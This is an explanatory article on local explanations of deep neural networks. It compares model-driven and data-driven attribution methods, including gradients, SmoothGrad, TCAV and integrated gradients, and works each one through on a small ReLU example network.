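# Model-driven and data-driven local explanations of deep neural networks

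## What a local explanation is

A local explanation is an account of why a trained neural network gave a particular output for a particular input. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", a local explanation is usually a heat map over the photograph whose colours show how much each pixel raised or lowered the network's score for "fireboat". A global explanation describes how the network behaves across all the photographs it might receive.

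Engineers and regulators want local explanations for somewhat different reasons. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out that medical images often contain artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis. A network trained on too few images may base its predictions on these artefacts, and an explanation can expose this before the system reaches patients. The legal interest is clearest in lending. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine this duty for decisions that rest on machine-learning models.

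Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing such explanations. Broadly, they fall into two families, which a 2020 survey by Liang and colleagues named model-driven and data-driven. Model-driven methods examine the numbers inside the network, while data-driven methods alter the input and record how the output changes.

### What a network computes

For the purposes of explanation, a trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called input features, and returns a score. The features may be pixel brightness values, a patient's test results or the amounts of each ingredient in a concrete mix. The score may represent the evidence for a label or the predicted strength of the concrete. A network that chooses among many labels computes a score for each, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. An explanation concerns one of those scores.

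The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this step as z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The result is the unit's activation, and the next layer takes these activations as its input. A "deep" network has many layers. Without the nonlinear function, many layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

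Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Anyone who has the network can inspect them, but there are too many to read. AlexNet, an image classifier, has 62 million parameters, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

A network with a single unit is enough to show where the difficulty of explanation comes from:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1)

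One example is a ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and 1, and a bias of −1. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum plus the bias is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and a local explanation has to account for the resulting output of 2.

### Gradients

The gradient of a network's output lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. At the input (1, 1), raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 raises the output of the example network from 2 to 2.02, and raising x2 by the same amount raises it to 2.01, so the gradient there is (2, 1). At (0, 0), the weighted sum is −1 and stays negative after a slight change to either input, so the output stays at 0 and the gradient is (0, 0).

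Software computes the gradient by running the input forward through the layers (the forward pass), then working back from the output to the inputs and multiplying rates of change along the way (the backward pass). *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) explains that training uses the same method, but to compute how an error changes with the weights rather than how an output changes with the inputs.

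A gradient describes a network's behavior only at the input where it is computed, and in a large network it may change quickly as the input changes. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16, another image classifier, consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracked the score for "barbell". The gradient of that score changed much more quickly than the score itself.

### Local against global

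The difference between local and global is clearest in a linear model, which is a weighted sum with no ReLU. Koenen and Wright observe that a feature's coefficient in such a model is its global effect, since it is the same for every input. The coefficient times the feature's value is the local explanation, the amount the feature contributes to a single prediction.

Ranking features by their effect per unit can give the opposite order from ranking them by their contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. Judged by the coefficients, the second investment is nearly ten times better. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. (The paper misprints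 the last figure as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 is correct.) A person who asks for an explanation could reasonably want to know either where the next dollar should go or where the existing capital came from, and may get the wrong answer if they don't say which.

The literature uses "local" in two senses. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficient a "local" attribution, because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and the product a "global" one. Koenen and Wright, like the surveys by Samek and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, use "local" for explanations of single predictions, which is the more useful sense.

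*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as a deep network's natural counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model. The match is imperfect because a linear model has one set of coefficients, whereas even the one-unit network above has a gradient of (2, 1) at one input and (0, 0) at another. Multiplying each slope by its input value therefore no longer has an obvious justification.

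### Attribution, baseline and completeness

An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input feature a score. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. Samek and colleagues give an example from a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one mix with a low predicted strength, low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. Local explanations can also take other forms, such as logical rules or similar examples, but most of the methods produce attributions.

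A feature pushes the output up relative to the output at a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, since calling something a cause means implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they use an all-black image. For the example network, the baseline will be (0, 0), where the output is ReLU(−1) = 0.

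The choice of baseline affects the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image among the common choices. Zero doesn't always mean "absent", since a blood pressure of zero would mean that the patient is dead, not that the measurement is missing. If the baseline of the example network is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is 1, so only the rise from 1 to 2 needs explaining. All of that rise is attributed to x2, because x1 has the same value in the baseline and in the input. In the paper's own example, the function x1·x2 at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x2. Both results are valid because each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

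Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. For the example network with baseline (0, 0), the two scores must sum to 2 − 0 = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this property matters most when someone uses the network's output as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. It makes sense only relative to a stated baseline, because the required sum changes with the baseline. With (1, 0), for example, the scores must sum to 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, therefore include the baseline in their definition.

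### Faithfulness

Completeness constrains the sum of the scores but not the individual scores. Scores of −48 and 50 also add up to 2, but nobody would accept them as an account of what the example network does. They lack faithfulness, which is a match between the explanation and what the network computes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at the prediction. Such an explanation does more harm the more convincing it is. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.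 They doubt that any explanation of a complicated model is perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information, and prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The meaning of "faithfulness" still varies between papers. Jacovi and Goldberg ask an explanation to reflect the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues ask it to reflect the model's behaviour for a particular input. These can differ. The network 0.5·ReLU(4·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) gives the same output as the example network for every input, but has different weights. Whether the two networks should have the same explanation depends on whether the internals are part of what needs explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. Testing faithfulness is harder still, and existing measures of it can disagree.

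### Looking inside, or changing the input

Someone with access to the network can read its weights, its activations for the input and its gradient. Methods that use these are fast because they need only one forward and one backward pass, or a modest number of them, however many features the input has. Their weakness, according to Ancona and colleagues, is that the scores are hard to relate directly to any change in the output. The scores do not measure what would happen if a feature were missing.

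The alternative is to take that measurement by replacing a feature with its baseline value, running the network again and comparing the outputs. This requires no access to the network's internals, and each number has a clear meaning. It is slow, however, because each feature or group of features requires another run. Ancona and colleagues (2017) cited cases in which a single image took up to hours. The result also depends heavily on how many features the experimenter removes at once.

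### How to divide the 2

The example network is small enough to run on every combination of its inputs being on (1) or off (0, the baseline value).

| x1 | x2 | 2·x1 + x2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each input gets credit for the output it produces alone. Then x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, which leaves 1 of the total output of 2 unassigned. This remaining 1 appears only when both inputs are on, and which input adds it depends on the order in which they switch on. If x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds the other 1. If x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 2.

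Inspecting the network's weights does not determine how much to attribute to each input either. Going by the weights, x1 would get 2 and x2 would get 1, but these add up to 3, and the total to attribute is only 2.

Without the ReLU, the weighted sum 2·x1 + x2 − 1 rises from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input. Of this increase of 3, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 1, regardless of the order in which they are changed. With the ReLU, the output stays at 0 while the sum rises from −1 to 0, so the output increases by only 2. Dividing the output between the inputs therefore requires deciding how to subtract the missing 1 from their contributions. If it is subtracted from x1's contribution, the scores are 1 and 1; if from x2's, they are 2 and 0; if it is split between them, the scores lie in between. All of these satisfy completeness, and the formula for f does not determine which is correct.

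No method of calculation can solve this problem, because the scores would have to be 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 but add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues proved a version of this for the methods they compared, showing that the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the function min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, for the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. One reasonable rule gives all the credit to x1 and another splits it evenly, and they conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Eight years later, Taimeskhanov and Garreau still found no consensus on what a correct explanation is.

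Even the table above is open to challenge if x1 and x2 always had the same value in the network's training data. The two middle rows would then describe inputs that never occurred, a problem Sarpong and Commey raise with their own two-feature example. The formula still gives outputs of 1 and 0 for those rows, but training never checked the network's behaviour there, and it is debatable how much those outputs help explain why the network gives 2 for (1, 1).

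## How the methods are divided into two families

*Explaining the black-box model*, a survey by Liang, Li, Yan, Li and Jiang in the journal *Neurocomputing*, covers only local explanations of deep neural networks. It divides the methods into model-driven ones, which use information from inside the network, and data-driven ones, which use inputs and the outputs they produce. Those inputs may be sampled or collected examples as well as altered copies of the one being explained. Liang and colleagues also used open-source software to reproduce the results of several methods. The choice of software can matter a great deal. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) got very different scores from two packages running the same method on the same network.

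The methods are divided by how they compute their scores, not by what the scores measure, which limits what we can predict from a method's family. For the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), a model-driven method can use a backward pass to compute the gradient at the input (1, 1), which is (2, 1). A data-driven method, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs, can produce the same explanation by raising each input by 0.01 in turn and dividing the increase in the output by 0.01.

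The two routes differ in how much computation they need. For VGG-16, which takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the first route needs a single backward pass, while the second needs 150,529 runs, one for the original image and one for each colour value. An engineer who knows a method's family therefore knows what access it needs and roughly how its computation grows, but in this case learns nothing about the scores.

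### Three groups on each side

*Predicting Bulk Average Velocity with Rigid Vegetation in Open Channels* (Meddage, Ekanayake and colleagues, 2022) introduces explanation methods to hydrologists and divides each family into three groups.

Meddage and colleagues class gradient-based methods, class activation maps and "correlation-score" methods as model-driven. Class activation maps use the network's last layers to show which regions of an image contributed to a label. Correlation-score methods are probably what others call relevance-score methods, which start from the output and divide it backwards through the layers until every input feature has a share. Meddage and colleagues describe the model-driven family as needing little compute and being easy to implement.

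The data-driven family contains perturbation-based, adversarial-based and concept-based methods. Perturbation-based methods mask parts of the input and compare the outputs. Adversarial-based methods look for a small change to the input that changes the prediction. Concept-based methods explain a prediction in terms of a human idea, such as "striped", for which someone has collected examples.

Meddage and colleagues recommend perturbation for their own models, specifically SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. They had few alternatives because their models were decision trees and ensembles of trees. A tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a tree has no layers from which to draw a class activation map. They ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that works only on tree models because it computes the scores from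 the trees' branches. By Liang's criterion that is a model-driven calculation, even though SHAP appears on the data-driven side of their list. DeepSHAP, a version for neural networks, also mixes the two approaches.

### Other places to draw the line

A common alternative separates model-agnostic methods, which work on anything that takes inputs and returns outputs, from model-specific ones, which work only on certain types of model. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, organises its methods this way. This division matches Liang's in most cases. *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, which examines how privacy techniques affect attributions, notes that gradient-based methods need access to the network's internals, while perturbation-based methods usually don't depend on a particular architecture.

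The two divisions differ because a method can need access to a network without needing a particular kind of network. Almost any neural network has a usable gradient, whatever its layers. *Translating theory into practice*, a paper on explanations for biomedical AI, notes that the original class activation map requires a global average pooling layer, which reduces each map of activations to its average. Both methods are model-driven and count as model-specific, but an engineer who switches to a new architecture can keep using the gradient and may be unable to use the class activation map.

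Surveys also tend to label whole papers, although one paper can contain methods that need different labels. A table in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) marks Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP as model-agnostic. That is right for the general method, but the same paper introduced DeepSHAP, which relies on the network's layers. The table marks Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 paper as not model-agnostic. That is right for their deconvolution method, which works backward through the layers. But the paper also uses occlusion, which works on any image classifier because the experimenter only covers part of an image and runs the network again.

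*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey for brain-imaging researchers, divides methods into backpropagation and perturbation. It then divides the backpropagation methods into those that compute the ordinary gradient and those that modify the backward pass. This division resembles Liang's, except that it covers only methods that produce heat maps and depends on the direction of the computation. The original class activation map multiplies the last activation maps by weights that the network already has and adds them up. This requires no backward pass, so the method fits well under "model-driven" but is not, strictly speaking, a backpropagation method.

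Other papers classify class activation maps in ways that are hard to reconcile. *Artificial Intelligence for Colonoscopy* lists them beside layer-wise relevance propagation, as methods that pass the output score backward to the input. *Explainable AI*, a review of brain-imaging applications, puts them under perturbation, together with the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of the class activation map, because gradient methods examine how a slight shift in the input affects the score. This is a fair description of the plain gradient, as the calculation with steps of 0.01 shows, but a poor one of class activation maps, because no step of the method shifts the input.

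The gradient may not match the effect of a large change to an input. In the example network at (1, 1), removing x1 by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 2, and removing x2 lowers it by 1, which matches the gradient of (2, 1). At (1, 0), the gradient is still (2, 1), but removing x1 lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0, because the ReLU doesn't go below zero. A model-driven score and a data-driven score can therefore agree at one input and disagree at another, even in a one-unit network.

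Peter and colleagues use four groups instead of two. They searched GitHub in December 2025 and narrowed 750 results to six packages that support classifying time series, such as heart recordings. The packages contain 51 explanation methods, which they sort into 25 gradient-based, 16 perturbation-based, 4 counterfactual and 6 "other". A counterfactual method returns an altered input that would have received a different label. For a refused loan, the altered input might be the same application with a higher income.

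The counterfactual group is defined by the form of the explanation, whereas the gradient and perturbation groups are defined by how the explanation is calculated. Liang's criterion would class a counterfactual method as data-driven if it tries altered inputs and observes the outputs. But some counterfactual methods use the network's gradient to find the altered input, and the criterion does not clearly place these in either family. The same problem arises with DynaMask, which Peter and colleagues count as perturbation-based. It alters parts of a recording but uses gradients to learn which parts to alter.

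The boundaries between these groups are also unclear in places. "Layer Activation" appears in the gradient-based group, although reading an activation requires no gradient, and "Layer/Neuron Activations" appears under "other". Liang's criterion works better here, since both are clearly model-driven. It works less well for Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which is also listed under "other". This method adapts an existing explanation method to time series by masking time points and features one by one, computing a relevance score for each, and multiplying the two scores. If the existing method is a gradient, the explanation draws on both the network's internals and altered inputs.

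Peter and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods handle large inputs efficiently but cannot explain dependencies between channels, such as the separate leads of an electrocardiogram. They write that perturbation-based methods can explain these dependencies but require more computation. The example network has such a dependency, because half of its output of 2 appears only when both inputs are on. The gradient, (2, 1), has no separate entry for this joint effect. Removing one input at a time also gives 2 and 1, so that perturbation method misses it too. The dependency becomes visible only when the experimenter also removes both inputs together, which lowers the output by 2 rather than by 3, the sum of the separate removals. A perturbation-based method can therefore reveal the dependency only if it changes inputs jointly, and not all of them do.

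Sources classify LIME differently, even though nobody disputes its steps. It makes altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network near that input. LIME is data-driven by Liang's criterion, and Peter and colleagues count it as perturbation-based. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) calls it "local approximation" and contrasts it with perturbation methods. This contrast rests on a real difference in how the results can be used, rather than in how they are produced. A perturbation heat map has to be recomputed for every image, while a fitted surrogate can be reused for further inputs as long as they don't change drastically.

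*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* also gives surrogate models a group of their own. It found no consensus among earlier surveys and adopted commonly used categories, including separate ones for concept-based and attention-based methods. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides the field into methods that pick out the important parts of an input, methods that explain a decision in ordinary language, and probing, which examines the network's internal states. These schemes seem unlikely to converge because they sort methods by different criteria, such as how the explanation is calculated, which models the method applies to, or what the user receives.

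### Other meanings of "data-driven"

The word "data-driven" can also be confusing, because in much of applied science it describes the model, not the explanation. *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models for Landslide Susceptibility* (2024) has a section on interpretation methods for data-driven models, meaning models that learn from data. One of the local methods it names is DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through a network's layers. In Liang's terms, DeepLIFT is a model-driven explanation, though the model it explains is data-driven in the landslide paper's sense.

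*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* uses yet another division, reviewing interpretability from "data, model, and information perspectives". Its table lists whether each method explains an instance or the model. Integrated gradients, a model-driven method in Liang's sense, is listed as explaining an instance.

The same table lists 2017 work on influence functions by Koh and Liang (a different Liang) as an explanation of the model. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would have changed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. The 2020 survey uses "data" to mean inputs to the finished network, not the examples that trained it, so it doesn't count influence functions as data-driven, though few methods fit the ordinary meaning of the term better. The two senses are easy to confuse because software packages offer both kinds of method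 side by side. Peter and colleagues include TracInCP, which traces predictions to training examples, and count it as gradient-based because it uses gradients from saved stages of training.

### Concept activation vectors

A heat map may show that a network relied on the flank of a zebra without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the shape mattered. *Artificial Intelligence for Colonoscopy* makes this complaint about pixel scores in general: they don't connect the highlighted pixels to any idea a person would recognise. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that scores such ideas directly. They called it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. For the concept "striped" and the label "zebra", it works as follows:

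1. Collect images that show stripes, and a second set of random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. The classifier places a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
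4. For the photograph that needs explaining, compute the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. Then multiply this gradient by v, component by component, and add up the products.

The result is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the direction of v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations that the photograph x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the part of the network from that layer to the score. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra".

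The example network can stand in for h if x1 and x2 are now the activations of two units inside an image classifier and the output is the score for "zebra". A photograph produces the activations (1, 1), where the gradient is (2, 1). Suppose the activations for the striped images are centred on (1.6, 1.8) and those for the random images on (1, 1), with both sets scattered by the same amount in every direction. The boundary then lies at right angles to the line between the two centres, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so stripes raise the score.

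Both the collected images and the gradient affect this number. If the striped images showed zebras, replacing them with pictures of striped fabric might move the centre of their activations to (0.4, 1.8). The vector would become (−0.6, 0.8) and the directional derivative −0.4, so stripes would appear to lower the "zebra" score even though the network and the photograph had not changed. A photograph with activations of (0, 0) has a gradient of (0, 0), so its directional derivative is 0 for any set of collected images.

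The directional derivative is a local explanation but not an attribution. It scores a concept instead of an input feature, it uses no baseline, and the scores for several concepts don't have to add up to any total. The TCAV score that Kim and colleagues report isn't local, because it is the share of a class's inputs for which the directional derivative is positive. If stripes raise the zebra score in 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. They fit the vector repeatedly against different random images and discard concepts whose scores could be due to chance. This protects against an unlucky set of random images, but does much less about the choice between zebras and fabric for the striped images, because those images stay the same.

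The classifications disagree about where such a method belongs:

| Classification | Where TCAV falls |
|---|---|
| Model-driven or data-driven, with the groups in Meddage and colleagues | Data-driven, as a concept-based method |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | Model-specific, because it needs activations and gradients |
| Backpropagation or perturbation, for heat maps | Outside the scheme, because it produces no heat map |
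| Peter and colleagues | Gradient-based |
| *Artificial Intelligence for Colonoscopy* | Concept-based, separate from all pixel-based methods |
| *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* | Closest to probing, because of the classifier in step 3 |

Many methods mix the two families to a lesser degree than TCAV. SmoothGrad, for example, adds noise to many copies of an input and averages their gradients, so it too uses both altered inputs and the network's internals. Most authors call it a gradient method, and the label matters little because the software generates the noisy copies automatically. With TCAV, a person has to choose the images, and the label can lead to practical mistakes. An auditor who sees it called "data-driven" might plan to use it on a commercial model that only returns predictions, and would be unable to complete step 2, which requires activations.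 If it is called "gradient-based", the auditor might assume that the score depends only on the network and the photograph, and would have no reason to ask which pictures of stripes were used.

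## Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest model-driven explanation is the gradient of a label's score with respect to the input pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by comparison with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to a label. Near any given image, a linear function approximates the nonlinear network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Small changes therefore affect the score most at the pixels with the largest gradients.

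A colour image has three gradients per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest, so a pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets a value of 0.9. The resulting map shows which pixels the class score is sensitive to, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower that score. They also used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner was trained on images with the objects' positions marked, unlike the gradient method. Gradients clearly carry some information about where an object is, but that doesn't make them faithful, since a network may recognise a boat partly from the water around it.

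The gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only feature and the output would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates too quickly for its value at any single point to mean much. They changed a photograph gradually by an amount too small to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. It swung considerably, while the network's label stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to add random noise to n copies of the image and average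 the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

The user sets the number of copies, n, and the noise level, which is the standard deviation of the noise as a share of the range from the darkest to the brightest value. Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level of 10–20% usually worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

In the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), noise affects SmoothGrad's result only near the point where the ReLU switches on. At (1, 1), a noise level of 20% almost never switches the ReLU off, so SmoothGrad gives (2, 1), the same as the plain gradient. The plain gradient is also (2, 1) at (0.5, 0.1), but it is (0, 0) at (0.4, 0.1), because the weighted sum there is just below zero. SmoothGrad gives about (1.18, 0.59) and (0.82, 0.41) at these two points. Similar inputs now get similar explanations, but these explanations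 describe the network's average slope over a neighbourhood whose size the user chose, rather than its slope at the input.

Smilkov and colleagues based their case for SmoothGrad on visual inspection of 200 random images, judging its maps more coherent than those from two other methods. They acknowledged that the speckles might correctly describe what the network does, in which case smoothing would hide something real. The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also push pixels outside the valid range. For a pure white pixel, half of the noisy copies are brighter than white, and such values never occurred in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples and puts its proportion as high as 12.6%.

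### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, which is also how contributions are computed in a linear model. For the example network at (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, although the output is 2.

The extra 1 comes from extending the slope at the input too far. Koenen and Wright derive the method from a first-order Taylor approximation, which estimates the output at zero by following the slope at the input in a straight line:

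f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi

For the example network, this predicts an output of 2 − 3 = −1 at (0, 0), but the real output there is 0. Gradient times input does not correct for this error of 1, so its attributions add up to 3, the increase in the weighted sum, instead of 2, the increase in the output.

Smilkov and colleagues note that, for images, the multiplication also makes maps look sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

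### Integrated gradients

The gradient is (2, 1) at the input, but it changes between there and the baseline. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, accounts for this by accumulating the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The point a fraction α of the way along this line is x′ + α(x − x′).

Over the course of this journey, feature i changes at a constant rate of xi − x′i per unit of α. It therefore changes the output at the rate (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the feature's score:

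IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows because, at every point on the path, the features' separate rates add up to the output's rate of change. Integrating this total rate from baseline to input gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′).

In the example network, the route from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the weighted sum plus the bias is 3α − 1. This is negative for the first third of the route, where the gradient is (0, 0), and positive for the remaining two thirds, where the gradient is (2, 1). The average gradient is two thirds of (2, 1), so the scores are (1.33, 0.67), which sum to 2.

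Large networks can saturate much earlier on the route. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a photograph gradually replaces the baseline. The score for the correct label rises at small values of α and then barely changes. The gradient at the full photograph is taken where the score is nearly flat, while integrated gradients also includes the gradients from where the score rises.

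### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy a set of axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution should have. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
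- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity, for example on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Integrated gradients satisfies both. It gives the network 0.5·ReLU(4·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) the same scores as the example network, even though their weights differ. Because the scores depend only on the network's outputs, someone without access to its internals could estimate them from its outputs on slightly altered inputs, as with the plain gradient.

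These axioms alone do not explain why the route should be straight. Raising the inputs one at a time also satisfies completeness, with scores of (1, 1) or (2, 0) depending on the order. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only route that always preserves symmetry, but other researchers found counterexamples. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have matching values, so a method can take the straight line in those cases and a different route otherwise.

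*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument by adding axioms. One is affine scale invariance, which requires, for example, that a temperature get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line gives a method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

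Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterizations concerns how a method splits credit for a product. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the credit, because x1 is 100 of the 101 factors. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which features switch on, gives each feature half. They find the first split more equitable, but doubt that any single method is best for every purpose. The uniqueness proofs are sound, so the choice of method depends on whether someone wants the extra axioms, which are much easier to dispute than completeness.

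### Steps and summation rules

Software cannot usually compute the integral exactly. It evaluates the gradient at m points along the route and averages the results, so the programmer has to choose m and where to put the points. Sundararajan and colleagues use a right-hand sum, which takes the end of each step:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

A left-hand sum takes the start of each step, and a midpoint sum takes the middle. With 50 steps, they give the following scores for the example network:

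| Rule | Values of α | Points with the ReLU on | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | 0.02, 0.04, …, 1 | 34 | (1.36, 0.68) | 2.04 |
| Midpoint | 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 | 33 | (1.32, 0.66) | 1.98 |
| Left-hand | 0, 0.02, …, 0.98 | 33 | (1.32, 0.66) | 1.98 |
| Exact integral | all from 0 to 1 | – | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 |

The differences are small here, but they grow as the number of steps falls. With a single step, the right-hand sum uses only the gradient at the input and gives (2, 1). This is gradient times input again, a special case that *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also points out. The left-hand sum with one step uses only the gradient at the baseline and gives (0, 0). More steps don't always improve the answer, since the midpoint sum happens to be exact with 3 steps but slightly off with 50.

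Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the required total. Users can therefore check the approximation against completeness. If the sum is too far from the total, they should run the method again with more steps. A sum close to the total doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in the scores of different features can cancel out.

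A subtler problem arises when the route runs along a kink in the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2) on the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal along the whole route, so the gradient does not exist at any point on it and integrated gradients is undefined. Software will still return scores, and most packages set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Writing the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 then gives all the credit to x2, while writing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1. The two formulas describe the same function, so implementation invariance can fail in practice even for a method that satisfies it in theory.

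### Whether to multiply

Some programmers leave out the factor xi − x′i and report only the average gradient. On the example network, this makes no difference at (1, 1), because both factors are 1, but at (1, −0.5) it changes the sign of the second attribution. The output there is 0.5, and the ReLU is on for only the last third of the path from (0, 0), so the average gradient is (0.67, 0.33). Multiplying by the input minus the baseline gives (0.67, −0.17), which sums to 0.5 as completeness requires.

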